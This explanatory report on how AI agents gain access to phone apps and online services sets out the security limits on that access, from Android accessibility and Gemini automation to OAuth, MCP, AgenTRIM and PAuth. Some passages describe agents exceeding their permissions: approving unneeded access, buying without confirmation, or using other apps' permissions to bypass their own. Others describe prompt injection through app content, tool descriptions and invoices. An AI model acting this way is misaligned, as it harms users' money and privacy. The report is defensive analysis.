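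An app needs separate permissions to use the camera, microphone, location and contacts. On Android it can also ask to read text messages, which iOS doesn't allow third-party apps to do. Android 17 narrows some of these permissions. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes a button that shares the user's precise location only while an app is open, and a contact picker that gives an app temporary access to chosen contacts instead of the whole address book.

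Even with all of these permissions, an agent couldn't open the supplier's message in the mail app or press "Pay" in the banking app. For that it needs access to other apps, which can also let it get around the limits of its own permissions, as on a Mac. For example, if a ride-hailing app shows the user's position on a map, an agent that can see the map can learn where the user is without location access.

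### Android's accessibility service

The oldest way for an agent to use apps on an Android phone is through the accessibility service, Android's version of the accessibility interface. The user installs the agent's app and turns on its service in the phone's settings. The app can then read the controls and text on the screen, work out the next step, and tap, swipe or type. This works in almost any app on any Android phone, in any country, without any work by those apps' developers. The user grants access to nearly all apps at once and can revoke it by turning the service off.

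Malware needs the same abilities as a computer use agent. *Advanced Protection Mode in Android 17 prevents apps from misusing Accessibility Services* (Paganini, 2026) lists spying, data theft and control of the device among the abuses Google wants to prevent. Google has responded with a store policy, a tool for developers and an operating system restriction.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* effectively bans computer use agents from using the service, because it forbids apps on Google Play from using it to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". An app may still follow a fixed script, such as turning on a setting when a certain event occurs. Verified accessibility tools may act autonomously if that helps people with disabilities, but a general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if some of its users have motor impairments. Those users may benefit most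 from an agent, but they depend on someone building one specifically for them.

A store policy doesn't apply to apps installed from elsewhere. But Android 17's Advanced Protection, an optional mode with the phone's strictest defences, removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labelled as an accessibility tool. Google says its malware scanner blocks apps that use this label falsely.

Phone makers can also give their own assistant a system-level permission, unavailable to ordinary apps, to read the screen and inject taps. ByteDance and ZTE did this with the Doubao phone assistant in China. The manufacturer then decides which apps the assistant may operate, how much of the screen it sees and how the user can stop it. Only people who buy that handset get the feature.

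### Gemini in a separate window

Google's own agent uses an Android framework called Computer Control, which is much more restricted. Suppose the bakery has run out of milk and the owner asks Gemini, Google's assistant, to order some. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes roughly this sequence:

1. Gemini requests a session and specifies the apps it wants to use, up to a maximum of six. Android permits one active session at a time.
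2. Android shows a dialog that asks the owner to let Gemini automate those apps.
3. Android opens the grocery app on a virtual display, so the owner can keep using the phone.
4. Gemini takes screenshots of that display and replies with taps, swipes and text.
5. Gemini hands control to the owner when a step needs a person, such as confirming the purchase.

Developers don't have to change their apps for an agent to operate them. Google decides which apps take part, and phone makers that offer the feature must follow its rules. According to Google's *VirtualDeviceManager* documentation, the agent must be on one allowlist and the app it operates on another. Google also keeps a denylist, and the user must have opted in. Only the phone's current assistant can use the feature. Manufacturers may shorten the allowlist of apps but can't add to it.

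Google doesn't publish the list of apps in which Gemini can automate tasks, but Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found it on his phones. On 12 November it contained 114 apps, up from 106 two days earlier, and a test version of Android had another 20. The feature started in March with six. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit app with the same name doesn't qualify.

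The choice of apps can look arbitrary to users. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato but not from its rival Swiggy. Microsoft Word and Outlook are on the list, yet Gemini couldn't operate either when Siddiqui wrote his article. The bakery's invoice would also be a poor fit, since Google advertises everyday tasks such as rides, travel, tickets, shopping and food.

#### What Gemini can see

Google said at launch that Gemini can access only a limited set of apps and not the rest of the device. This keeps Gemini out of other apps but doesn't restrict what it can read inside the ones it uses. Gemini works with the app's existing data, so if a grocery app shows the owner's home address and past orders, Gemini can read them too. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*, Google processes the contents of the virtual screen in the cloud.

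Apps often open other apps, for example to show a map or a sign-in page, so a limit on which apps an agent may use needs a rule for this. Ramin defined three such rules in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, a change to Android's source code. The strictest allows only the apps named for the session. A looser one also allows apps that have no icon for the user to launch. The loosest allows everything except the component that shows permission prompts. The code change doesn't establish which rule phones now use, but even the loosest would stop Gemini from granting an app access to the microphone. This matters because *“Allow” to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that phone agents sometimes approve access their task doesn't need.

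#### How the user stops it

While Gemini works, the owner can tap "View progress" to watch, take control or stop the task. If the owner does something else, a notification stays at the top of the screen and can't be dismissed. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* also describes a general setting with three choices: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow".

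Finer controls were not yet available for much of 2026. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promised switches for individual apps later in the year, and a history of which assistants had used which apps in the past 24 hours. In August, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported an empty "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version.

The "Do not allow" setting turns off only screen automation. Gemini can still use Connected Apps, which link it to apps and services without the screen and have their own settings. An owner who wants to keep Gemini out of a particular app has to check both settings.

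#### Where it is available

Google first offered screen automation in the United States and South Korea. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, reports that Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan on 10 November. Google's newest AI features for Android, including screen automation, run on the Pixel 10 and 11, Samsung's Galaxy S26 and latest foldables, and one new Motorola phone. Users must be adults and, according to Google's help page, cannot use it with work or school accounts.

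Independent evidence of how well Gemini operates apps is mostly anecdotal. In Siddiqui's test, Gemini found the restaurant and dish he wanted on Zomato, chose the right portion and left the payment to him. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used it for groceries, food and rides and found it futuristic but imperfect. Neither tried to attack it, but Google warns that instructions hidden in an app could lead Gemini to change a delivery address or place an order without confirmation.

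### Functions that apps offer

An app can also let an agent skip its screen. On Android 16 and later, a developer can use AppFunctions to offer specific operations, such as creating a task or searching emails. As Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains, the process works like this:

1. The developer marks the functions that agents may use and describes what each one does.
2. A software library turns these into a file, which Android uses to build an index of the functions on the phone.
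3. An agent with the permission `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` looks up the functions and their descriptions.
4. The agent picks a function and fills in its inputs, and the app's own code does the work.

In one of Google's examples, `createTask` accepts a title, a time and a place, and returns the new task. An agent with only this function couldn't read or delete the user's other tasks, and nobody would have to work out what its clicks do.

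A function can still be too broad. Another of Google's examples, `searchEmails`, accepts any search term. Google suggests using it to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and then adding the ingredients to a shopping list. An agent could use the same function to find password reset emails. To prevent this, the mail app's developer would have to offer a narrower function, such as a search limited to one sender the user has chosen.

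Developers decide which functions their apps offer, but Google decides whether Gemini can use them. In May 2026, only trusted testers had the connection to Gemini, and Google still limited it to a small number of apps and agents. A newer version of Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* tells developers to apply for a preview of the Connected Apps platform. Users would then manage the connection in Gemini's settings. The overview doesn't describe a way for users to allow one function in an app and refuse another, so users, whose data is at stake, may have less precise control than developers.

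#### App Intents on the iPhone

Apple's equivalent is App Intents, which developers use to make an app's content and actions available to Siri. In July, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that a test version of iOS 27 let the new Siri AI use information from other companies' apps. Apple announced on 3 November that any app can now offer custom actions in a developer preview, and that Siri can find content that doesn't fit Apple's predefined types (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*). Developers can also write "skills" to teach Siri how to combine several actions.

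In *Teaching Siri to talk about your favorite walks in Walk Mate*, Degirmenci (2026) shows how finely a developer can control what Siri can access. His app stores a name and a starting point for each favourite walk. He marked the name as a property, which lets Siri read it aloud, but left the starting point's coordinates unmarked, keeping them to pass to Maps later. He didn't include the rest of the route. A screen agent that opened the same walk would see the whole route on the map.

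Siri's new abilities may also make it less obvious which app is about to act. Tsai quotes the journalist Benjamin Mayo, who explains that a user with a ride in progress can ask Siri to "change the ride address" without naming the app. A user with two ride apps might want to know which one Siri has picked. iOS has long let users turn off Siri for individual apps in the settings. This is a better safeguard against Siri using the wrong app than trying to interrupt an action that takes a second.

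Few people can use the custom actions yet. iClarified's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) reports that developers can test them internally and submit them to the App Store from spring. iPhone owners in the EU may wait longer. Tsai quotes one developer who saw no prospect of getting Siri AI on iOS there.

### One-time codes

A bank that texts a code to confirm a payment assumes that only the account holder can read the code. If the banking app and the messages are on the same phone, an agent with access to both can enter the code itself, so the code doesn't prevent the agent from making a payment without the account holder's approval.

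Android withholds these codes from most apps for three hours, by which time they have normally expired. During the delay, an app with permission to read text messages gets no notice that the message has arrived and can't find it in the message database. However, according to Google's *Behavior changes*, the delay covers codes in ordinary text messages only for apps built for Android 17 or later. For apps built for earlier versions, it covers only codes in certain special message formats.

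Google also exempts some apps, including what it calls "the default SMS assistant app". Google should clarify whether that means only the messaging app or also the phone's general assistant, the only app that can use Computer Control.

Notifications can expose the same codes. PiunikaWeb (2024) reported that Google was testing a separate permission for sensitive notifications, apparently to hide codes from untrusted apps. Neither this permission nor the three-hour delay is designed to protect codes shown on the screen. An agent that opens the messaging app through the accessibility service can probably read the code there as the user would. The delay also doesn't apply to emailed codes, since they aren't text messages.

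### Payments and fingerprints

Gemini is supposed to hand control to the user before it enters a password or payment details, signs in, creates an account or completes a transaction. It is also meant to check with the user before messaging a driver or changing an address. But Google says only that Gemini "may pause", and warns on the same help page that it could buy something without permission. Google holds the user responsible if that happens.

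The caution probably exists because Android enforces the list of apps, while Gemini itself must recognise the last step of a purchase. Some apps charge a saved card after a single tap on a button that might say "Confirm", "Book" or "Done".

A fingerprint or face scan is a stronger check because an agent can't supply one. If the bakery's bank requires a scan for every payment, the agent can fill in the form, but the owner has to approve the payment. If the bank requires a scan only when the app opens, an agent with accessibility access could use the app after the owner unlocks it in the morning.

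App developers can also protect the payment screen. On Android 16 they can mark part of a screen as sensitive, which stops any accessibility service that isn't a genuine accessibility tool from reading or pressing it. Revolut, a financial company, told Google that it was replacing its own protection against such malware with the official version. Developers can also set `FLAG_SECURE`, which keeps an entire window out of screenshots. Google recommends the flag to apps that want to keep their contents from Android's on-device AI features, because an older opt-out no longer works in apps built for Android 17. Google's guide to Computer Control doesn't explain whether Gemini would get a blank image when an app sets the flag.

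### The lock screen and the microphone

The lock screen keeps a stranger from giving the agent orders. Google (2024) said that Android users can control how apps such as Gemini respond on a locked phone. The safest setting for an agent that can open other apps is to ignore requests until the owner unlocks the phone. Gemini continues a running task in the background after the user closes the chat, but Google's help page doesn't cover what happens if the phone then locks.

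Gemini also responds to "Hey Google", so a phone with this feature on has to keep listening for the phrase. Google promises that Gemini starts automating only when the user tells it to, but the phrase could also come from a television or another person nearby. The permission dialog gives the user a chance to notice an unintended request, unless they have already chosen "Always allow".

An agent may also be able to use the microphone through another app's permission. With accessibility access, it could open a voice recorder that already has microphone permission and press "Record". Android's microphone indicator would light up, but this helps only if the owner is looking at the screen. Gemini's screen automation could do this only if Google had put the recorder on the list of apps it can operate.

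### Coverage and control

| | Accessibility service | Gemini screen automation | Functions offered by apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the apps | The user, with one switch | Google; phone makers can only remove apps | Each developer, subject to Google's or Apple's approval |
| Apps covered | Almost all | 114 listed in mid-November 2026, some not yet working | Few so far |
| What the agent sees | The screen, except protected parts | The screens of the apps in the session | What the function returns |
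| Narrowest choice for the user | The whole service | One session | Usually one app |

Of these options, only the accessibility service could handle an old or obscure app, but it is also the hardest to limit, so Google has good reason to keep agents away from it. Screen automation is a reasonable compromise for ordering groceries and taxis, where the worst likely outcome is an unwanted order.

Functions are easier to limit because the developer has already separated one operation from the rest of the app. But many small developers will never do the work that functions require, just as they will never write the declarations that AC4A and ceLLMate rely on. Functions must also go through Google's or Apple's process, and a company that earns money from people browsing its app may not want to offer them.

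Gemini's screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as Connected Apps, so a developer who offers narrow functions that way doesn't also open the whole screen to Gemini. A bank could let Gemini prepare a payment to a saved supplier, offer no function for adding payees or raising the transfer limit, and ask the owner for a fingerprint before sending the money.

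## Connections to outside services

An agent can use a service without a screen if the service has a programming interface. Through a connector, it can search mail, add a calendar event, save a file to online storage, order from a shop or look up a customer in a company's database. Each request normally carries a token or key, which the service can check against what the owner has allowed. In a signed-in browser session, the agent has the owner's access. To pay the bakery's invoice through connectors, the agent would need one for the mail service and another for the bank.

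### One OAuth grant, step by step

Most such connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. If the bakery owner connects an agent to the business's mail, the grant runs roughly like this:

1. The agent program opens the mail provider's authorisation page in the owner's browser and lists the OAuth scopes it wants. A scope is a label, such as `mail.read`, that states what the holder of a token may do.
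2. The owner signs in and sees a consent page with the agent's name and a description of the scopes.
3. If the owner agrees, the browser passes a short-lived code back to the agent program.
4. The agent program exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token as well.
5. The agent searches for the supplier's invoice and attaches the access token to the request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover a search.
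6. The access token expires, often after about an hour, and the agent program uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the owner.
7. When the owner removes the agent in the account's settings, the provider cancels the refresh token.

Access tokens expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. The agent can still keep its own access for months by using a refresh token to get new access tokens.

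Revocation can also take effect late. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, rates how easily an OAuth token can be revoked as "deployment-dependent".

### Access to one invoice means access to the mailbox

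Gmail has no scope that covers only messages from the flour supplier. The narrowest ordinary scope that lets an outside program read message text, `gmail.readonly`, covers every message in the mailbox. The `gmail.metadata` scope leaves out message text and attachments, so an agent with only that scope couldn't read the invoice. Read-only access is still much safer than a signed-in browser, since the agent can't send or delete mail.

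Surapani and colleagues note that a scope like `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents, the permitted recipients, the number of uses or when the task ends. Similarly, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a bank using ordinary scopes can check whether the agent may make transfers, but not whether it may send $640 to the flour mill. They don't think finer scopes such as `transfer_up_to_500` would fix this, because every combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and some amounts depend on a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

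Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program ask for consent to a particular transaction, including the amount and the recipient. Sharma and colleagues object that a task with many steps would then need consent for each one. That is a fair objection to using the extension for every calendar lookup, but the extension would work well for one payment to one supplier, and a bank should probably ask about each new payee anyway.

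Until services offer something better, the owner could have suppliers send invoices to a separate address and connect the agent only to that mailbox. The scope would still cover the whole mailbox, but the mailbox would contain only invoices.

### What an MCP server offers

Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is now the common standard for connecting models to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the number at the start of the year.

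An MCP server gives an agent program access to a service through tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of its inputs. A server for the bakery's accounts might offer `find_invoice`, which takes a supplier's name, and `create_payment`, which takes a payee, an amount and a reference. The agent program requests the list of tools and shows it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the agent program sends the call, and the server returns the result.

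Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, lets a server leave out any tool that the token's scopes don't permit. For example, the server can hide a delete tool from a model with read-only access. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the agent program show the inputs before sending them, but a product can skip both and still comply.

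#### How authorisation works

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that runs as a program on the owner's computer normally takes its credentials from the local environment. These may be just an access key that somebody pasted into a settings file, with no consent page and no narrow scopes.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth for remote servers. The agent program sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to its authorisation server. The refusal should also name the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`. The owner then goes through the usual consent page.

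The specification also requires the agent program to state which MCP server a token is for. A server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it and must not pass on any token it receives. If an attacker steals the token for the bakery's calendar server, that token shouldn't work on the mail server.

The agent program should request only the scopes (permissions) it needs. But if the server refuses a request without specifying the required scopes, the program requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use. If a careless developer lists every scope the server supports, the first consent page will ask the user to approve them all.

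Many MCP servers may not follow the current authentication rules. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

#### Asking for more during a task

Suppose the owner also wants the agent to save the paid invoice in online storage, but the agent's token covers only `files:read`. The server refuses the upload with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists `files:write` as the missing scope. The agent program then requests a new token that covers `files:write` and the scopes it requested earlier, and retries the upload.

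Model Context Protocol (2025) lists this kind of incremental consent among its November 2025 changes. Incremental consent makes it practical for the owner to grant little access at first, and the request for more comes when the reason for it is obvious. For example, a request to write files makes more sense just after the agent has tried to save one.

The drawback is that the agent's access only grows. The agent program keeps the earlier scopes because the steps that read files would fail with a token that had only `files:write`. But the process has no step for giving up `files:write` once the agent has saved the invoice. After a few varied tasks, an agent that started with very little access could have access to most of what the service offers.

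#### What a tool's description is worth

An MCP tool can carry four hints about its behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so an agent program should assume an unlabelled tool may destroy data.

However, a hint doesn't restrict the tool. In a post from March, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Agent programs must therefore distrust hints from untrusted servers. Most agent programs trust any server that has been installed, which makes this rule much weaker in practice. At the time of the post, none of them showed the hints in their approval prompts.

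Microsoft warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, and that the model may follow them as if the developer had written them. The owner can't see these instructions on the consent page, which describes scopes but not the text the model will read.

Tool hints are useful for a company that runs its own servers and wants to skip needless confirmations. For a server that a stranger wrote, the owner should rely on the token's permissions instead. If the token doesn't permit deleting files, the service will reject a deletion request regardless of the tool's hints.

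### Five levels at which to cut access

OAuth scopes mostly decide which kinds of operation an agent may use. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege needs limits at five levels, which would apply to the bakery's invoice like this:

| Level | What the limit decides | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Mail search and payments, but no payroll tools |
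| Invocation | Whether this step needs the chosen tool | No payment while the agent is still looking for the email |
| Arguments | Which recipients, amounts, files or searches are allowed | $640 to the flour mill's account |
| Data | How much the tool returns to the model | The invoice, without the rest of the conversation |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that reads the PDF can't pay anyone |

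The first level is the easiest to set up, but it would not stop a hijacked agent from paying the wrong account with a tool it is allowed to use, whereas the third level would. Limits on data matter most for privacy, because once a message has reached the model, a later rule can't undo the exposure.

Delegation needs its own limit because agents often give parts of a task to other agents. In the survey's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

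One remedy is a token that its holder can restrict before passing it on. Macaroons, an older design for such tokens, carry conditions such as a time limit or a permitted recipient. The main agent could add "read this file only" to its token and give the restricted token to the sub-agent. This works only if the service can interpret the added conditions and checks them.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes how some developers now limit their agents. Of its 35 participants, eight limited which tools their agents could use or how the agents could use them, and nine controlled access to data and tools. Some also blocked combinations of tools that could send sensitive data to the wrong service. These groups may overlap, and a study of 35 people can't show how common such limits are across the industry.

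*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that tokens that limit an agent's access more tightly can complicate a workflow and need extra infrastructure to manage. A small business is unlikely to build that infrastructure, so its agent will probably have the product's default limits.

### AgenTRIM: fewer tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with the first two levels. Before anyone uses the agent, the system searches the agent's code for tools and runs each one to confirm what it does. It then rewrites the tools' descriptions to match the observed behaviour and labels each tool by risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and those that change something are high-risk.

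During a task, the agent proposes the tools it wants to use next, and AgenTRIM decides which ones it gets:

| The agent proposes | It gets for this step |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All the low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Just the ones it proposed |
| A mixture | All the low-risk tools, while the high-risk calls wait |

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so a hijacked agent can't use that reasoning to persuade the second model to approve a payment.

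Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on the AgentDojo benchmark, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with attacks. It let through fewer attacks than any of the benchmark's four built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. AgenTRIM also removed hidden instructions from tool descriptions, which cut the success rate of such attacks to zero. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. The comparison with newer defences is less certain because the figures for those defences come from their own papers.

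AgenTRIM would withhold the payment tool from the bakery's agent until the agent was ready to pay. But every reading tool stays available during low-risk steps, so the limit does little to keep the mailbox private. The second model's summary also draws on the tools' output, including text from the invoice. If an attacker has changed the account number in the PDF, the payment may look like normal progress on the task.

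### PAuth: permission for one exact operation

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose in place of ordinary scopes, works on the arguments. The user approves a task once, and every service involved works out for itself which calls the task requires. In their example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive a copy.
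2. A model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the calls that the bank should expect. Chase should expect a transfer to the Citi account of `balance / 4`, provided that `balance > 1000`.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and makes the payment.

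If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. The agent can't forge the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key. The permission also covers only this task, unlike a transfer scope that stays in force for later tasks. Hossen's test service similarly checked each approval against a list of what the task authorised.

The team tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. All 100 did after the team rewrote the vague ones, for instance by adding the new amount to a request to "check and update my rent payment". Translation by the model cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, and every service involved has to pay for its own translation.

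The results are impressive, and the right parties do the checking. But the tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, unlike "Pay the invoice my flour supplier emailed", which doesn't include an amount or an account number. The bank would have to ask the owner for these details, as CSAgent would, or the agent could look them up first and add them, highlighted, to the task for the owner to sign. PAuth can guarantee that the bank carries out what the owner signed, but not that the supplier's PDF was genuine.

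Each service also receives the text of the whole task. If the task were to pay a medical bill and email the receipt to a relative, the bank would learn about the email too. PAuth also requires the services to adopt it, or an organisation to run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks calls on the services' behalf.

### Whether a service can tell the agent from its user

An OAuth token is tied to a particular program as well as a particular user, so a mail provider can record that the bakery's agent, rather than the owner, searched the mailbox. A signed-in website session usually doesn't show this difference. But the token doesn't identify the task, and if the agent handed the job to a sub-agent, the provider may see only whose credential the sub-agent used.

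Shared credentials prevent a service from treating the agent differently from other users. If the agent, the bookkeeping program and a part-time assistant all use one access key, the key has to allow everything that any of them needs. The service can't refuse the agent a payment that it accepts from the bookkeeping program. Its log shows the same name for all three, so the owner can't tell which of them paid a false invoice. Replacing the key cuts off all three, which gives the owner a reason to delay replacing it.

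Personal agents commonly connect to outside services with the user's own credentials. Pirch and colleagues observe that OpenClaw-style agents need access keys and the user's account credentials to do their work. Companies have a related problem with agents that employees set up without registering them, often using their own logins or a shared key. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents.

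The usual advice is to give each agent its own identity and to keep the user's identity attached to its requests. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends checking both before every tool call. A service could then apply the agent's limits or the user's, whichever are stricter, so an agent allowed to make payments couldn't make one for an employee who isn't allowed to.

Standards groups are mostly trying to adapt existing standards. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on applying current identity and authorisation standards to software agents and asked for comments. The paper proposes a demonstration project and sets no rules. A draft standard called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization, or AIMS, would treat an agent like other automated software with delegated authority, while preserving the details of the user it acts for. Surapani and colleagues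 find that there is not yet a widely adopted vocabulary for stating the purpose a human approved in a form that services can enforce.

In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that employers can now grant access to Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers centrally, through the system that handles staff logins. Employees get the approved connections when they sign in, without going through a consent page for each one. This saves a lot of clicking and gives the employer one place to manage access. It also means that an employee may have an agent connected to several services without having seen what it can do in any of them.

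Withdrawing an agent's access is harder than closing an employee's account, because there are more reasons to do it. Surapani and colleagues list the end of a task, a leaked credential, a detected prompt injection and a change of model among the triggers. They recommend four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A company can suspend an agent while investigating it, and retiring an agent keeps records that deletion might destroy. They also recommend a new approval when an agent gains tools, since an agent approved to read calendars may later be able to send mail.

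Cancelling access across organisations remains an unsolved problem. If the bakery's agent has given a narrower token to a sub-agent at another company, cancelling the agent's token may not cancel the sub-agent's. The sub-agent could keep reading the mailbox until its own token expires.

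## What separate permissions allow in combination

An agent that may only read mail and browse the web can still leak a private email, because it can carry the text from one application to the other. Owners usually approve an agent's permissions one at a time, and each can look harmless, so someone who checks them separately will miss this risk.

### A graph of four permissions

Drawing the permissions as a graph makes these combinations easier to find. The agent and each application or service are points. An arrow runs from an application to the agent if the agent may read from it, and from the agent to the application if the agent may write to it. Information or instructions can travel along any path that follows the arrows, so the agent could affect anything such a path leads to.

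Suppose the bakery's agent may read mail, edit a document that the owner shares with staff and a supplier, open websites, and approve staff requests, such as a request to see a folder. Mail is read-only, but the other three permissions work in both directions. Editing the document includes reading it, opening a page sends out a web address that can contain data, and approving a request involves reading what the requester wrote. Together they create nine paths between applications:

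| The agent reads | It can then write to the document | It can then contact a website | It can then approve a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Private mail reaches staff and the supplier | Private mail reaches the site's owner | An email prompts an approval |
| The document | (same application) | The document's contents reach the site's owner | A comment prompts an approval |
| A website | A stranger's text reaches staff and the supplier | (same application) | A web page prompts an approval |
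| A request | Its details reach staff and the supplier | Its details reach the site's owner | (the intended use) |

Removing any one permission leaves several of these paths open:

| Permission removed | Paths left |
|---|---|
| Read mail | Six: document to website, document to approval, website to document, website to approval, request to document, request to website |
| Edit the document | Four: mail to website, mail to approval, website to approval, request to website |
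| Open websites | Four: mail to document, mail to approval, document to approval, request to document |
| Approve requests | Four: mail to document, mail to website, document to website, website to document |

Blocking websites doesn't keep the mail private, because the agent can still copy it into the document, where the supplier can read it. If the owner also makes the document read-only, only two paths remain, and both require approval at the last step.

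Approvals need special care because they can add arrows to the graph. If the agent approves a colleague's access to the payroll folder, payroll data can reach someone new, even though none of the agent's four permissions refers to payroll.

The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent that can read and write in *n* applications has *n*(*n* − 1) direct paths between them, or 12 for four applications and 380 for twenty. Most will be harmless, and each is only a possibility, but nobody is likely to check 380 of them by hand.

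### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) develops a formal version of this graph for companies with many agents. Parisel argues that least privilege misses any ability an agent has to approve access that it doesn't hold itself or to act through other agents. "Least autonomy" therefore limits both an agent's direct access and what it can bring about through approvals and other agents.

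The theory first measures the distance between two actions. It arranges the company's resources in a tree that runs from the whole company through divisions and teams to single resources. If the smallest branch containing two resources is *D* levels below the top, their basic distance is 2^−(2*D*+1). Resources that share only the top of the tree are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four.

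Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2 that depends on the more sensitive of the two resources, and calls the result the blast radius. In the paper's example, a wire transfer in finance and a software release in engineering share a branch one level down. The distance between them is 1/8 and the multiplier is 1.75, so their blast radius is 0.21875.

One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or communicate with it directly. Parisel treats every direct channel as two-way, since even a reply can contain instructions. For a shared resource, the strength of the influence is the largest blast radius between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The graph includes an arrow between two agents if this strength reaches a threshold, θ, that the company chooses.

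An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No two actions in an agent's effective autonomy have a blast radius above a set budget.
2. The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
3. No agents "collude", which in this theory describes an arrangement of permissions and doesn't imply intent. Two agents collude if one can influence the other and either of them can approve the other's access. They also collude if the influence connects areas that company policy keeps apart.

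Parisel proves that the distance between two resources is never greater than the larger of their distances to any third resource. This keeps the measure consistent with the tree, so sensitivity can't cause two resources in one team to be rated further apart than two in different divisions. Parisel also proves that lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a finding of collusion.

The worked example has ten agents, a θ of 0.21875 and a budget of 0.5. One agent requests a release and writes the evidence that another agent reads before approving it. Both agents have an effective blast radius of 0.21875, well within the budget, and the company has allowed the link between them. They still fail the third condition because the requester can influence the decision about its own access. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably miss this.

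The same example shows a weakness in the theory. The arrow from requester to approver exists only because the requester can write a market-risk report and the approver can read a deployment policy in another division, though neither document has anything to do with the approval. If the approver lost access to the deployment policy, the influence strength would fall to about 0.055 and the arrow would disappear. The case would then no longer count as collusion under the theory, even though the requester would still be writing the approver's evidence. Setting θ to zero fixes this, but the company then has to review every contact between agents.

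The theory makes several other assumptions that matter for computer use agents. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero, so reading a file and deleting it count as equally close. A bank's payment form and its transfer limits would also be zero apart unless someone listed them as separate resources. The theory ignores time, so it treats a one-minute approval the same as a permanent one. The collusion check requires two agents, so the bakery's single agent wouldn't trigger it despite its nine paths. People who email the agent don't appear in the graph, although a company could add them as if they were agents.

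Parisel presents the theory as a way to find arrangements that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for it. The only test so far is on the invented company in the example, so nobody knows how many of the theory's warnings would be useful in a real company.

### Ways to cut the paths

The simplest defence is to forbid certain combinations of permissions. A company could decide that an agent that reads mail may never approve requests, or that an agent may not open new websites after it has read private mail. Such a rule can block the combination while leaving each permission available for other tasks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe Progent, a language for writing rules about which tool calls an agent may make and under what conditions. On one benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 41.2 to 2.2 percent.

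But some tasks require the forbidden combination. To pay the flour supplier, the agent has to read private mail and then send some of what it read to the bank's website. The rule needs an exception for the bank, for example by including it in a list of permitted network destinations.

#### Tracking where data came from

A rule that only allows or refuses access can't limit what the agent does with the data afterwards. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one server. The agent must be able to read the key, but it shouldn't send the key anywhere except that server.

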